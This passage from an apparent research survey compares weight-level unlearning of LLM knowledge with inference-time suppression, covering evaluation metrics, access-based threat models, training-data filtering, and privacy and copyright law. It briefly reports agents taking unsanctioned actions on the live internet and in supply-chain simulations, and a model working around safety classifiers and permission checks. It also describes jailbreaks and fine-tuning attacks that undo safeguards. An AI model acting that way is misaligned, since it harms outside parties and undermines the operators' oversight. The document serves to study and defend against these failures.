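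*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a weight-level method, reports soft prompts, in-context unlearning, DExperts and prompts that tell a model to pretend to forget as "inference-time controls", and keeps them separate from weight-level methods when it compares how much computation the methods need. Treating them as controls makes sense because they show what score an operator can reach without changing the weights. A weight-level method's score counts in its favor only if it beats that score or if the method does something else that the benchmark measures.

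**Testing the metrics.** *OpenUnlearning* (2025) examined twelve metrics with a 1B Llama model. It measured each metric's faithfulness, which is how often the metric ranked a random model from a pool that had the target knowledge above one from a pool that lacked it. It also required robustness. The score should not suggest that knowledge has come back after quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. And when the unlearned model is retrained on some of the forgotten material, it should not recover faster than a model that never had the knowledge. The embedding attacks lacked this comparison.

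*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied the same approach to thirteen metrics for models that process images and text. BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, ranked first overall, and ROUGE-L second. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that TOFU uses was the most faithful but less robust than the truth ratio.

A fixed refusal shares almost no words with the correct answer, so both of the top metrics would give it a nearly perfect forgetting score. Even a metric that perfectly separates a pool of models that have the knowledge from a pool of models that lack it can misclassify a filtered model, because the filter hides knowledge that is still in the weights. Separating the pools is a useful test of a metric's faithfulness, but it doesn't answer the validity argument unless the first pool includes models behind filters.

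Quantization doesn't reliably distinguish suppression from unlearning either. Fan and colleagues used negative preference optimization to unlearn the book portion of MUSE, and found that rounding the model to 4 bits raised its score on the knowledge it was meant to forget from 2.1 to 30.3. Rounding didn't change the same method's accuracy on WMDP. GUARD-IT, which removes no knowledge from the weights, held up under 4-bit and 8-bit rounding because Turani and colleagues computed its vectors from the rounded model.

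Retraining on the forgotten material distinguishes suppression from unlearning in the weights, provided that the tester gets the weights without the guardrail. Every suppression method then fails because the tester has the original model, so the test is useful only for comparing weight-level methods. Those methods also rank differently on this test than on others. In Fan and colleagues' results, negative preference optimization resisted such retraining better than RMU, while RMU held up better on multiple-choice questions after training on unrelated tasks.

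## Who can reach the model: hosted use, fine-tuning access and released weights

Most people who use a large model have no access to its weights. They type into a service whose operator controls what happens before and after the model computes a reply. Some customers can also fine-tune the model, employees can run it directly, and a thief may copy the weights. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them.

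Security researchers usually classify attackers by how much they can see. A black-box attacker only sends questions and reads answers. A gray-box attacker also knows facts about the model, such as its architecture, and a white-box attacker has full access, including the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses these classes to describe the attacks unlearning has to withstand. It puts relearning, which means training a model on a little related material to bring knowledge back, in the gray-box class. But training a model takes the weights or an operator who offers fine-tuning, not just knowledge of the architecture, so the table sorts people by what they can do. Its entries are judgments based partly on measurements and partly on how the methods work.

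| Who | Does suppression hold? | What it depends on | What weight-level unlearning would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | Mostly | How well the guardrail handles indirect questions | Little |
| Determined user of a hosted model | Often, but not always | How hard the guardrail is to get around, and how fast the operator reacts | A second barrier, if the same trick doesn't defeat both |
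| Customer who may fine-tune a hosted model | Separate filters hold better than instructions | Whether the operator keeps its filters around the tuned model | Little, because fine-tuning can undo it by accident |
| Staff member | Only if they can't run the model directly | Internal access controls | Nothing, unless the company also locks away or deletes the original weights |
| Thief of the weights | No | Security against theft | A delay, probably short for a thief who can fine-tune |
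| Downloader of an open model | No | Whether the downloader chooses to run the guardrail | Protection against people who use the model as it comes |

### Users of a hosted model

Thaker and colleagues assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions about the forgotten material but doesn't design attacks or adapt to earlier answers. Liu and colleagues assume a more capable user, who may see the scores of the output tokens and try to get around the gate or the model's own refusals. Both groups assume that users can't access the weights.

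Suppression's main weakness against ordinary users is indirect questions. Weight-level methods often fail on the same questions, so adding one would help little. Neither approach protects against a user who has kept old answers. If a service described Carmen Montenegro's books last month and now replies that it has never heard of her, anyone who compares the two replies can tell what the operator removed. Thaker and colleagues note that such comparisons, called differencing attacks, may be possible even when users see only a model's outputs.

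A determined user will look for a prompt that the guardrail doesn't catch. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic judged in June that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. A classifier can therefore make forbidden answers rare, but an operator can't count on it to stop every attempt.

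The operator of a hosted model can see attacks and respond to them. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A user who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, but a user blocked after 50 attempts has only about a 0.5% chance. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI says it guards against cyber abuse by training the model to refuse, running classifiers around the system, and looking for abuse afterwards to disrupt it. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Blocking users and looking for abuse afterwards both require the model to run on the operator's servers.

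### Customers who may fine-tune

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the operator trains a copy on the customer's examples and runs the copy on its own servers. The training changes the copy's weights, but the customer never receives them, and the operator can keep filtering questions and answers.

Methods that depend on the model's behavior are less secure. An instruction works only while the model obeys it, and the customer's training may make the model less obedient. ECO's noise strength and GUARD-IT's steering vectors are set for the original weights and may not work with the new ones. A logit offset relies on the smaller models sharing the large model's preferences, which fine-tuning can change. A malicious customer could also train the model to phrase forbidden answers in ways the output filter doesn't recognize, so the operator has to check both the training data and the replies.

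Weight-level unlearning may do even worse here. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while preserving its processing of harmless text. When they fine-tuned the treated models on WikiText, a general text collection unrelated to biology, the protection quickly stopped working. A customer could therefore restore hazardous knowledge by accident while adapting the model to an ordinary task. Other methods may last longer, since Fan and colleagues found that RMU held up fairly well on multiple-choice questions after training on unrelated tasks.

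### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now sells different levels of access to the same weights. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model.

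When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user which model replied. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason by default. Because the older model roughly approximates a model without the newer one's abilities, its reply should look more like real ignorance than a fixed refusal does. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives.

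The replacement also changes benchmark scores. On cyber tests such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would have measured the classifiers and the fallback model, and could have concluded that the new weights added almost nothing. Anthropic therefore tested the model without safeguards to measure its underlying ability, and with them to measure what the public would get. It concluded that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it fell short of Anthropic's threshold for developing novel chemical or biological weapons.

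Anthropic first planned to use hidden suppression on requests for help with frontier AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's statement that users would not see these safeguards, which would limit the model through methods such as changed prompts and steering vectors. These are close to the embedding and activation methods tested on TOFU and WMDP, and share the drawback that a wrongly flagged user gets a worse answer without knowing why. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism, and its June 11 changelog records the switch to a fallback model.

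Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the two models have identical weights. Vetted life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar program for cybersecurity. Enterprise customers also get some of Mythos 5.1's ability through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, but they don't get the broader access that vetted users receive.

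Changing a safeguard is also easier than changing the weights. Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, and it reduced the number of harmless requests that the model's classifiers block. It acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless uses and are more likely to trigger than those on its Claude Opus 5 model.

### Staff and outside testers

Like vetted partners, Anthropic's biology and chemistry red teams have used a model with fewer safeguards. They used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without its training to refuse harmful requests. The company deliberately removes the suppression for these testers, so protection depends on who gets access and what the company records. Unlearning the knowledge from the weights would add protection only if the testers also had no access to the original weights, and then they could not measure what the original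 model can do.

Outside evaluators need the same access. If a model rarely does something dangerous while its classifiers are running, the low rate could come from either the model or the classifiers. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A simulation like this measures whether an agent goes beyond its task and does not directly measure its knowledge.

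OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite trend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding tasks and a cyber evaluation give an agent different reasons and opportunities to exceed its instructions.

Removing safeguards for a test also creates a risk during the test. In another evaluation, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. It is unclear from these results whether classifiers would have stopped the actions, but testers need other controls when they work with a model without safeguards.

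AI agents working inside a company can also bypass its safeguards. During internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, usually to finish a user's task. An operator that relies on a wrapper therefore has to restrict what both its employees and its agents can change.

### Running the model without the wrapper

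A hosted service consists of the model's weights, which are a set of files, and the program around them. The program adds the system prompt, runs the gate, sends the question to the model and checks the reply. Someone who copies the files can run the model in ordinary software, without that program. If they ask what Carmen Montenegro writes, the model answers "historical fiction", as it did before the operator suppressed anything.

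Someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak or further training to recover the suppressed knowledge. If the operator used an instruction, they can leave it out of the prompt. If the operator used a soft prompt, corrupted embeddings, steering or a logit offset, they can skip that step of the computation. In-context unlearning stops working too, because its relabeled examples are only in the prompt. A thief who copied the whole system would get even more, since some guardrails store the forbidden answers or use a small model that has learned them.

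The developer of an open model can publish a filter alongside the weights and recommend its use. A company that builds a children's homework app on the model will probably include the filter, but a person who wants the forbidden material can run the model without it. The filter therefore protects willing users from harmful output, but it can't protect other people from a user who wants that output.

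Theft creates the same situation for a model the operator never meant to release. In its June system card, Anthropic wrote that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state actor could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such actors were prioritizing this. It called the overall risk of catastrophe from novel chemical and biological weapons low, but higher than for any of its previous models. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the admission is significant because the company's public product depends on a wrapper.

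Access to a hosted model can also be withdrawn after release, which is impossible once the weights are published. The US government restricted Fable 5 in 2026 and later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic made the model available worldwide again on July 1 (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Weight-level unlearning should have its clearest advantage when weights are stolen or released, because it changes the file that the thief or downloader gets. Someone who runs the treated model without changing it will usually find the knowledge harder to reach. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further, which removes much of the advantage.

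Thaker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be more robust than prompts or filters against attempts to recover the data. O'Brien and colleagues, citing a series of studies, later concluded that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing methods for making models resist tampering. They quote earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which further training can quickly remove. So both approaches may leave most of the original knowledge in place. A person who has the weights can run the model without the prompt or filter, but has to train a fine-tuned model further to remove its wrapper.

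Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of forgetting. Behavioral suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge, representation-level attenuation weakens the internal patterns that carry it, and true forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting. Gradient ascent, for example, is further training that leaves the underlying representations largely intact, though researchers often describe it as training in reverse.

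They then match the depth of forgetting to the kind of material. They consider behavioral suppression enough for copyrighted text, but think memorized personal data needs at least attenuation and hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting. The last two requirements assume a fairly capable attacker. Elsewhere they say that behavioral suppression is sufficient against casual attempts by someone who can only send questions. A company that keeps its weights secure could therefore accept less than they recommend for personal data. A company that publishes its weights may need more than suppression even for a novel, since a downloader can run the model without the suppression and make it recite the text.

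O'Brien and colleagues also ran a necessary control for recovery tests, giving the same training to models that had never seen most of the relevant material. Those models stayed much less knowledgeable, so the treated models recovered faster mainly because they still held some of the knowledge.

### Models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* tests a third option, filtering documents out of the training data instead of removing knowledge after training or suppressing it during use. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered data.

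The pipeline for filtering training data resembles the two-stage gates that operators run on questions. A language model compiled a blocklist of terms from the documents supplied with WMDP's biology questions. Training documents with fewer than two listed terms passed, and these made up about 92% of the main training data. A small classifier could then judge the rest, so that ordinary biology articles weren't removed just for mentioning pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase.

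Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where chance is 25%. A model with no hazardous knowledge might therefore score well above 25% by exploiting such patterns. ECO's scores of about 24% may be lower than a retrained model's, which would be another case of overshooting. To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others.

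On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general ability. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking gave similar results, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better when the options were hidden.

The difference appeared under fine-tuning, where the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the models treated after training could withstand. General fine-tuning on WikiText did not raise their scores either. But the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They think good data may be the main obstacle, since building WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.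 A state could easily afford that.

These models were small, were not trained as chat assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The result may not carry over to a much larger model, which could work out some missing facts from ordinary science. AISI was more cautious about open protein models, reporting in October 2026 that filtering their training data was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

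Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies that filtered out toxic text, where the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies. They suggest that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, but very little to be rude or comply with a harmful request. They also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing ones. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores.

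A more basic weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, with the help of a language model, from the abstracts of biology papers. In a closed-book test, a model saw only the question, while in an open-book test it also saw the abstract that contained the answer. Filtered models did well in the open-book test. Circuit breaking lowered performance even in that test, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. No combination withstood fine-tuning together with the open-book test.

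This result limits what any kind of unlearning can achieve. If a model that never trained on the forbidden data can use forbidden text from a web search or a pasted document, a perfectly unlearned model could too. O'Brien and colleagues note that the person could also read the text without a model's help, so the added danger may be small. That argument becomes weaker as models get better at explaining difficult papers and combining them. A hosted service can check pasted text with an input filter, but someone running a downloaded model can skip that check.

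### Suppression, unlearning or both

Suppression alone makes the most sense when the weights stay with the operator and different people need different access. A hospital's researchers may need information about a pathogen that the public version of the same model should withhold. With suppression, the operator can serve both groups from one set of weights, as Anthropic does. Unlearning would require a second model, and the operator would still have to protect the first. Suppression is also faster. An operator can add a name to a filter within minutes and remove it just as quickly if the request to block it was a mistake. Liu and colleagues list timeliness among their goals because users can keep extracting the information until the problem is fixed.

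Unlearning alone makes the most sense for a model that will run where nobody maintains a wrapper, such as on phones or in other companies' products. Once the weights are changed, every copy has the change, with no gate to slow each reply and no list of forbidden subjects to store. Most people who download such a model will never try to restore the unlearned knowledge. Thaker and colleagues add that companies building products on an open model have reasons to adopt a version that produces less harmful material, including fear of liability.

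One determined downloader can weaken this case by restoring the knowledge and publishing the result for everyone else. For a weapons topic, the developer has to plan for the most capable person who might do this, not the average user. People may be unlikely to go to that trouble for a private person's address. If the developer knows about the material before training, filtering it out of the data gives stronger protection than unlearning it later, but filtering can't satisfy a deletion request that arrives after the model is finished.

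Using both makes sense when a hosted model holds dangerous knowledge and a failure of either protection would be serious. Suppose an attack gets past the filter in a share $p$ of attempts, and the unlearned model would still reveal the answer in a share $q$. The share $P$ of attempts that defeat both lies somewhere between

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p,q).$$

With $p=2\%$ and $q=30\%$, the two protections together would let through 0.6% of attempts if their failures were independent. If every attempt that got past the filter also brought the knowledge out of the model, they would let through 2%, the same as the filter alone. Independence is doubtful when both protections are weak against the same kinds of input. For instance, if a developer used only English examples to train the filter and unlearn the model, a question in Hindi might get past both.

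Filtering the training data and suppressing at inference time may complement each other, since filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model and suppression can check what users give it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model search it only for trusted users who need it. A thief who took the weights would not get the database. No one has yet published a test of this design on a frontier model, and it depends on documents in the prompt being a good enough substitute for having learned the subject.

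The choice between these options depends mostly on facts about the deployment:

- **Whether the weights have left or will leave the operator.** If they have already been published with the data in them, no later change can reach those copies. If the developer plans to publish them, suppression won't protect the new release either.
- **Whether the people who hold them can fine-tune.** Weight-level unlearning gives useful protection against someone who only runs the model, and much less against someone with suitable data and the skill to train it.
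- **Whether the knowledge is available elsewhere.** AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For general cyber skills, guarding a hosted model may therefore buy only a few months before an open model offers similar help. A private person's details may exist in no other model, so hiding them can matter for as long as the model is in use.
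- **Whether some users legitimately need the knowledge.** If nobody does, the operator can remove it from the weights without having to maintain two versions.

An operator can answer most of these questions from its own plans and contracts. It can't know whether someone will steal its weights, so if it relies on suppression to withhold dangerous knowledge, it also relies on its security team to protect the weights.

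## Whether suppression satisfies privacy and copyright law

An operator that keeps its weights secure may still have legal obligations to the people whose material went into the training data. Someone who wants her data deleted, or a publisher whose lyrics a model outputs, may have a right to have the material removed from the model, or only a right to stop the model from reproducing it. Suppression can prevent the reproduction, but it leaves the material in the model.

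Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, that unlearning research has confused removal with suppression. Removal applies to particular items in the training data, which the developer can delete before training a new model, while suppression applies to anything the system might output, wherever the knowledge came from. The researchers think suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove a piece of training data.

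Removing material from the training data does not guarantee that it stays out of a model's outputs either. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model without one woman's records, a user who types in her age and address might still get a correct guess about her health, based on the records of similar people. If her complaint is about what strangers can find out, filtering the model's answers may help her more than retraining would.

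### What the GDPR requires of a model

Papers on unlearning often assume that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models as well as training files. Bogen and colleagues note that this is still open to debate. The answer depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose main job is to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, took up this question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though no one could point to a record there. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

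- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident.

National authorities judge case by case whether suppression satisfies privacy law, and they have to consider every means of recovering the personal data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A filter can make queries much less likely to reveal personal data, but it does not affect what someone could extract from the weights, which the company holds. If the company's own means of extracting data count, it will find it hard to argue that a filter has made its model anonymous. This is an inference from the EDPB's test, and regulators may apply it differently to a well-guarded service. CNIL, the French data protection authority, has recommended robust filters in the system around a model as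 one way to prevent the processing of personal data.

A filter does even less for a company that trained its model unlawfully. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* explains that an authority can order the erasure of the data even if nobody has requested it. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists possible measures, including fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of all or part of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model.

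How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on whether the model still holds personal data. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the unlawful training should not affect that operation. If personal data remains, authorities assess the effect case by case. A second company that deploys the model should also check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. Bogen and colleagues argue that if a person objects because a company trained on her data without permission, hiding the data from users may not be a relevant remedy.

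### When a regulator accepts a filter

In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to answer a request to erase data from a model. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it allows a company to filter the system's outputs instead, if the company can show that the filter works.

Whether a request is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure could cause, and how much the remedy would cost the company. CNIL gives two examples:

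- A public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes what public figures do. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company can in principle refuse.
- A model that helps insurers was trained on real cases, and its answers reveal how much one person received for a claim. The company must in principle offer a solution.

CNIL also accepts filters as a stopgap. A company normally has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex. If it will not retrain within that time, it can filter the person's data until the next training run. CNIL tells companies to keep following the research, because they may have to grant requests they can refuse today once unlearning methods improve.

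A filter must be robust, which according to CNIL means that people cannot circumvent it. No filter measured so far meets this standard if it is taken literally. Even Anthropic's exchange classifier had a few serious weaknesses, and a simple name search missed some answers on TOFU. CNIL probably does not intend such a strict reading, since it asks for realistic and proportionate solutions in the same guidance.

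The Court of Justice of the European Union used a more practical standard in a 2019 case about Google. As Bogen and colleagues describe it, the court required Google to remove links from the results that users in the EU see when they search for a person's name, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" those users from reaching the links. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest match to this version of the right to be forgotten. Name filters also work best on searches by name. A user can get past one by describing a person without naming her, but the ruling, as Bogen and colleagues describe it, concerned only searches by name.

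The comparison has limits because a search engine points to pages that other people published, and those pages remain online after it removes the link. A language model can write the statement itself and can make it up. CNIL expressly includes people who object because a model has falsely accused them of a crime or presented them as dead.

### General rules or a list of names

An operator could store the name of everyone who has asked for erasure and block those names. CNIL, the French data protection authority, prefers general rules that detect personal data in any answer and replace it with pseudonyms, unless the service is meant to provide personal data. Named entity recognition, a standard technique for finding names of people and places in text, can do the detection. General rules also protect people who never made a request, and the operator does not have to keep a list of those who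 did.

CNIL treats filtering by a list of names as a fallback. An operator that uses such a list has to keep it secure and check whether the filter makes it easier to work out who is on it. If answers about listed people look different from answers about everyone else, an outsider may be able to identify who objected.

A public example of this problem came in late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. ChatGPT began to write Mayer's name again after OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake, but that explanation did not cover the other names.

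Anyone could test whether a name was blocked by asking ChatGPT to write it, and the error drew attention to people who may not have wanted it. A filter that matches only a name also blocks everyone else with that name. A reply closer to what a model that knew nothing about the person would write might have hidden which names were blocked, but it might also have contained a false statement about a real person.

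Storing the data to be suppressed may itself violate privacy law. Huang and colleagues claim that in-context unlearning does so because the operator keeps a growing list of sensitive records for its prompts. CNIL's acceptance of a secured list of names suggests that keeping some data to honor a request can be lawful, but in-context unlearning keeps full records rather than only names.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has learned anything about a person. CNIL suggests that a company ask her for the prompts that seem to bring out her data, and it recommends an internal procedure for querying the model with carefully chosen prompts. If a chatbot searches the web or a document store before it replies, the data may come from there, and the model may have learned nothing about her. In that case, retraining the model would not help, and the company would have to deal with the search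 results or the document store.

A model's provider may not run the service that people use. CNIL expects the provider to ensure that either it or the company deploying the model puts the filters in place. After retraining, the provider should supply the new version and may need a contract that requires customers to use it. Such a contract may work with business customers, but it does little about people who have already downloaded the weights.

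### Copyright in outputs

A company might copy a work when it assembles a training dataset, when it trains a model and when the model produces an answer. In the United States, the copying at each stage may be defensible as fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. Bogen and colleagues expect courts to be less willing to accept fair use for an answer that closely resembles the original, unless it parodies or comments on it. Suppression can address the part of a claim that concerns such answers.

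Courts decide case by case whether an answer copies a work, using a test called "substantial similarity" that nobody has reduced to a formula. Blocking runs of identical words therefore catches only the clearest copies. A parody of a song and an unlicensed copy of it may also share many words but differ in legal status, and a filter that checks only the text has no information about how the user will use it.

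A filter may also have to recognize the protected work. To stop a system from drawing Spider-Man, an operator needs a classifier trained to recognize him. Bogen and colleagues conclude that even if a developer removed the character from the model, the whole system would probably still contain information about him.

Guardrails have nevertheless helped settle part of one copyright dispute. In January 2025, a federal court in California approved an agreement between Anthropic and several music publishers, including Concord and Universal Music, who had sued it over song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to maintain its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. The publishers can notify Anthropic if they think the guardrails have failed. The agreement did not settle whether training on the lyrics infringed copyright, and the publishers continued to pursue that claim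 in court.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a copy of a work, a filter leaves that copy in place. Two European courts reached different results in November 2025 on whether weights contain such a copy.

The Munich Regional Court ruled in favor of GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics were stored only as parameter values. It also held that the text and data mining exception did not cover this memorization. The court found that the answers containing the lyrics were a further infringement and held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible.

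In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued before the High Court in London that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had brought this copy into the United Kingdom. The judge rejected the argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim over the generated images after Stability blocked the prompts in question, so suppression gave Getty the practical result it wanted on that claim.

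The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the courts applied different laws to different facts. When a language model reproduces a song word for word, that is strong evidence that it memorized the song. An image generator that learned general patterns from millions of photographs may hold no recoverable copy of most of them. Both are first-instance rulings, and higher courts can disagree with them.

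Under the Munich reasoning, suppression alone would not solve an operator's problem, because even a perfect filter would stop the infringing answers but leave the memorized lyrics in the parameters. The filter might also make the infringement harder to prove, since GEMA's case relied on what ChatGPT wrote. Under the English reasoning, a model that stores no copies has nothing to remove, so a rights holder's remaining concerns would be what the model produces and how the developer trained it.

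Retraining a model without a song may not settle whether the original model copied it. Suppose a songwriter says that a model copied her song, and the company trains a second model without it. If the second model produces a similar song, the company could argue that her song was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues think this argument is weak, because other copies, cover versions or quotations of the song may still be in the training data. If the second model doesn't produce a similar song, that wouldn't prove her song was the cause either, because training involves chance, and two models trained on the same data can write different songs in response to the same prompt.

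### Evidence that a deletion took place

A person who asks for erasure usually cannot inspect the model. Tiwary and colleagues argue that she is entitled to evidence that the company complied. They point out that inference-time methods do not change the weights and therefore provide no evidence of deletion in the parameters.

An operator that uses suppression can still provide evidence of how the system behaves by reporting how often a filter missed questions on a test set, or by letting outsiders try to get around it. Bogen and colleagues expect that the legal test for suppression would be whether the company made a reasonable effort, measured partly by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. The person concerned can also ask the service about herself, but a few harmless answers do not show how it would respond to other questions.

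Changing a model's weights does not by itself prove that data has been deleted from it. Tiwary and colleagues cite work showing that a company can forge a record of its training steps by reordering the data. They also consider membership inference attacks too weak to verify deletion in large language models. Even a company that retrains from scratch cannot prove the deletion to an outsider just by providing the new model.

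In one proposed test, the company checks its own unlearning by comparing the original model with the unlearned one. For each record, it calculates $G$, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the text, which the sampler also uses to reject drafts. If unlearning affected only the requested records, $G$ should be large for those and close to zero for everything else.

The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted record has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. For example, three deleted records might have gaps of 7, 5 and 0.2, and three retained records gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The deleted record has the larger gap in eight of the nine pairs, so the score is about 0.89. A score of 1 means every deleted record has a larger gap than every retained one, and 0.5 means the gaps do not distinguish the two groups.

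Some weight-level methods score badly on this test. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and twenty TOFU authors to forget, gradient ascent scored 0.62. Tiwary and colleagues therefore add a further round of training, called GAPWIDEN, with the penalty

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\max(0,\,m-G)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\,\text{cost of any gap}\,\big].$$

They set the margin $m$ to 6 and both weights, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, to 1. A deleted record with a gap of 2 adds a penalty of 4, while one with a gap of 6 or more adds nothing. At a gap of 6, the unlearned model assigns each token a probability about 400 times lower than the original does, on average. After this training, gradient ascent's audit score rose to 1.00.

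A large gap also makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect. Tiwary and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only the model's answers and looks for signs such as refusals or repeated text. They measured the attacker's advantage as the distance from chance, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For gradient ascent, the advantage rose from 0.10 to 0.30 after GAPWIDEN. Their sampler brought the advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, so gradient ascent was slightly easier to detect with the complete system than without it.

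The results were also worse on the MUSE benchmark, where the forget and retain sets share many names and phrases. On news articles, the average audit score rose from 0.85 to 0.99, but the retained-knowledge score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the sampler also rejected correct answers about material meant to be retained.

The audit score is limited evidence of erasure. The company calculates it with models that outsiders cannot see, and the paper reports each method's best result from four ways of measuring the gap. GAPWIDEN also trains the model to produce a large gap, so a high score shows that the training met its objective. The unlearned model could still hold the information in another form even if it assigns a deleted text a very low probability.

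The sampler's answers also come from the original model, so the audit certifies a change in a model that isn't used to generate them. Under the EDPB's test, the original model might contain personal data and be subject to erasure requests.

Unchanged weights may matter less for this test than Tiwary and colleagues suggest, because they calculate the gap from output probabilities, not the parameters. An operator that uses a logit offset also has two sets of probabilities, one with the offset and one without, and could calculate the gap the same way. The result would show only that the offset lowers the probability of the person's data while the offset is running.

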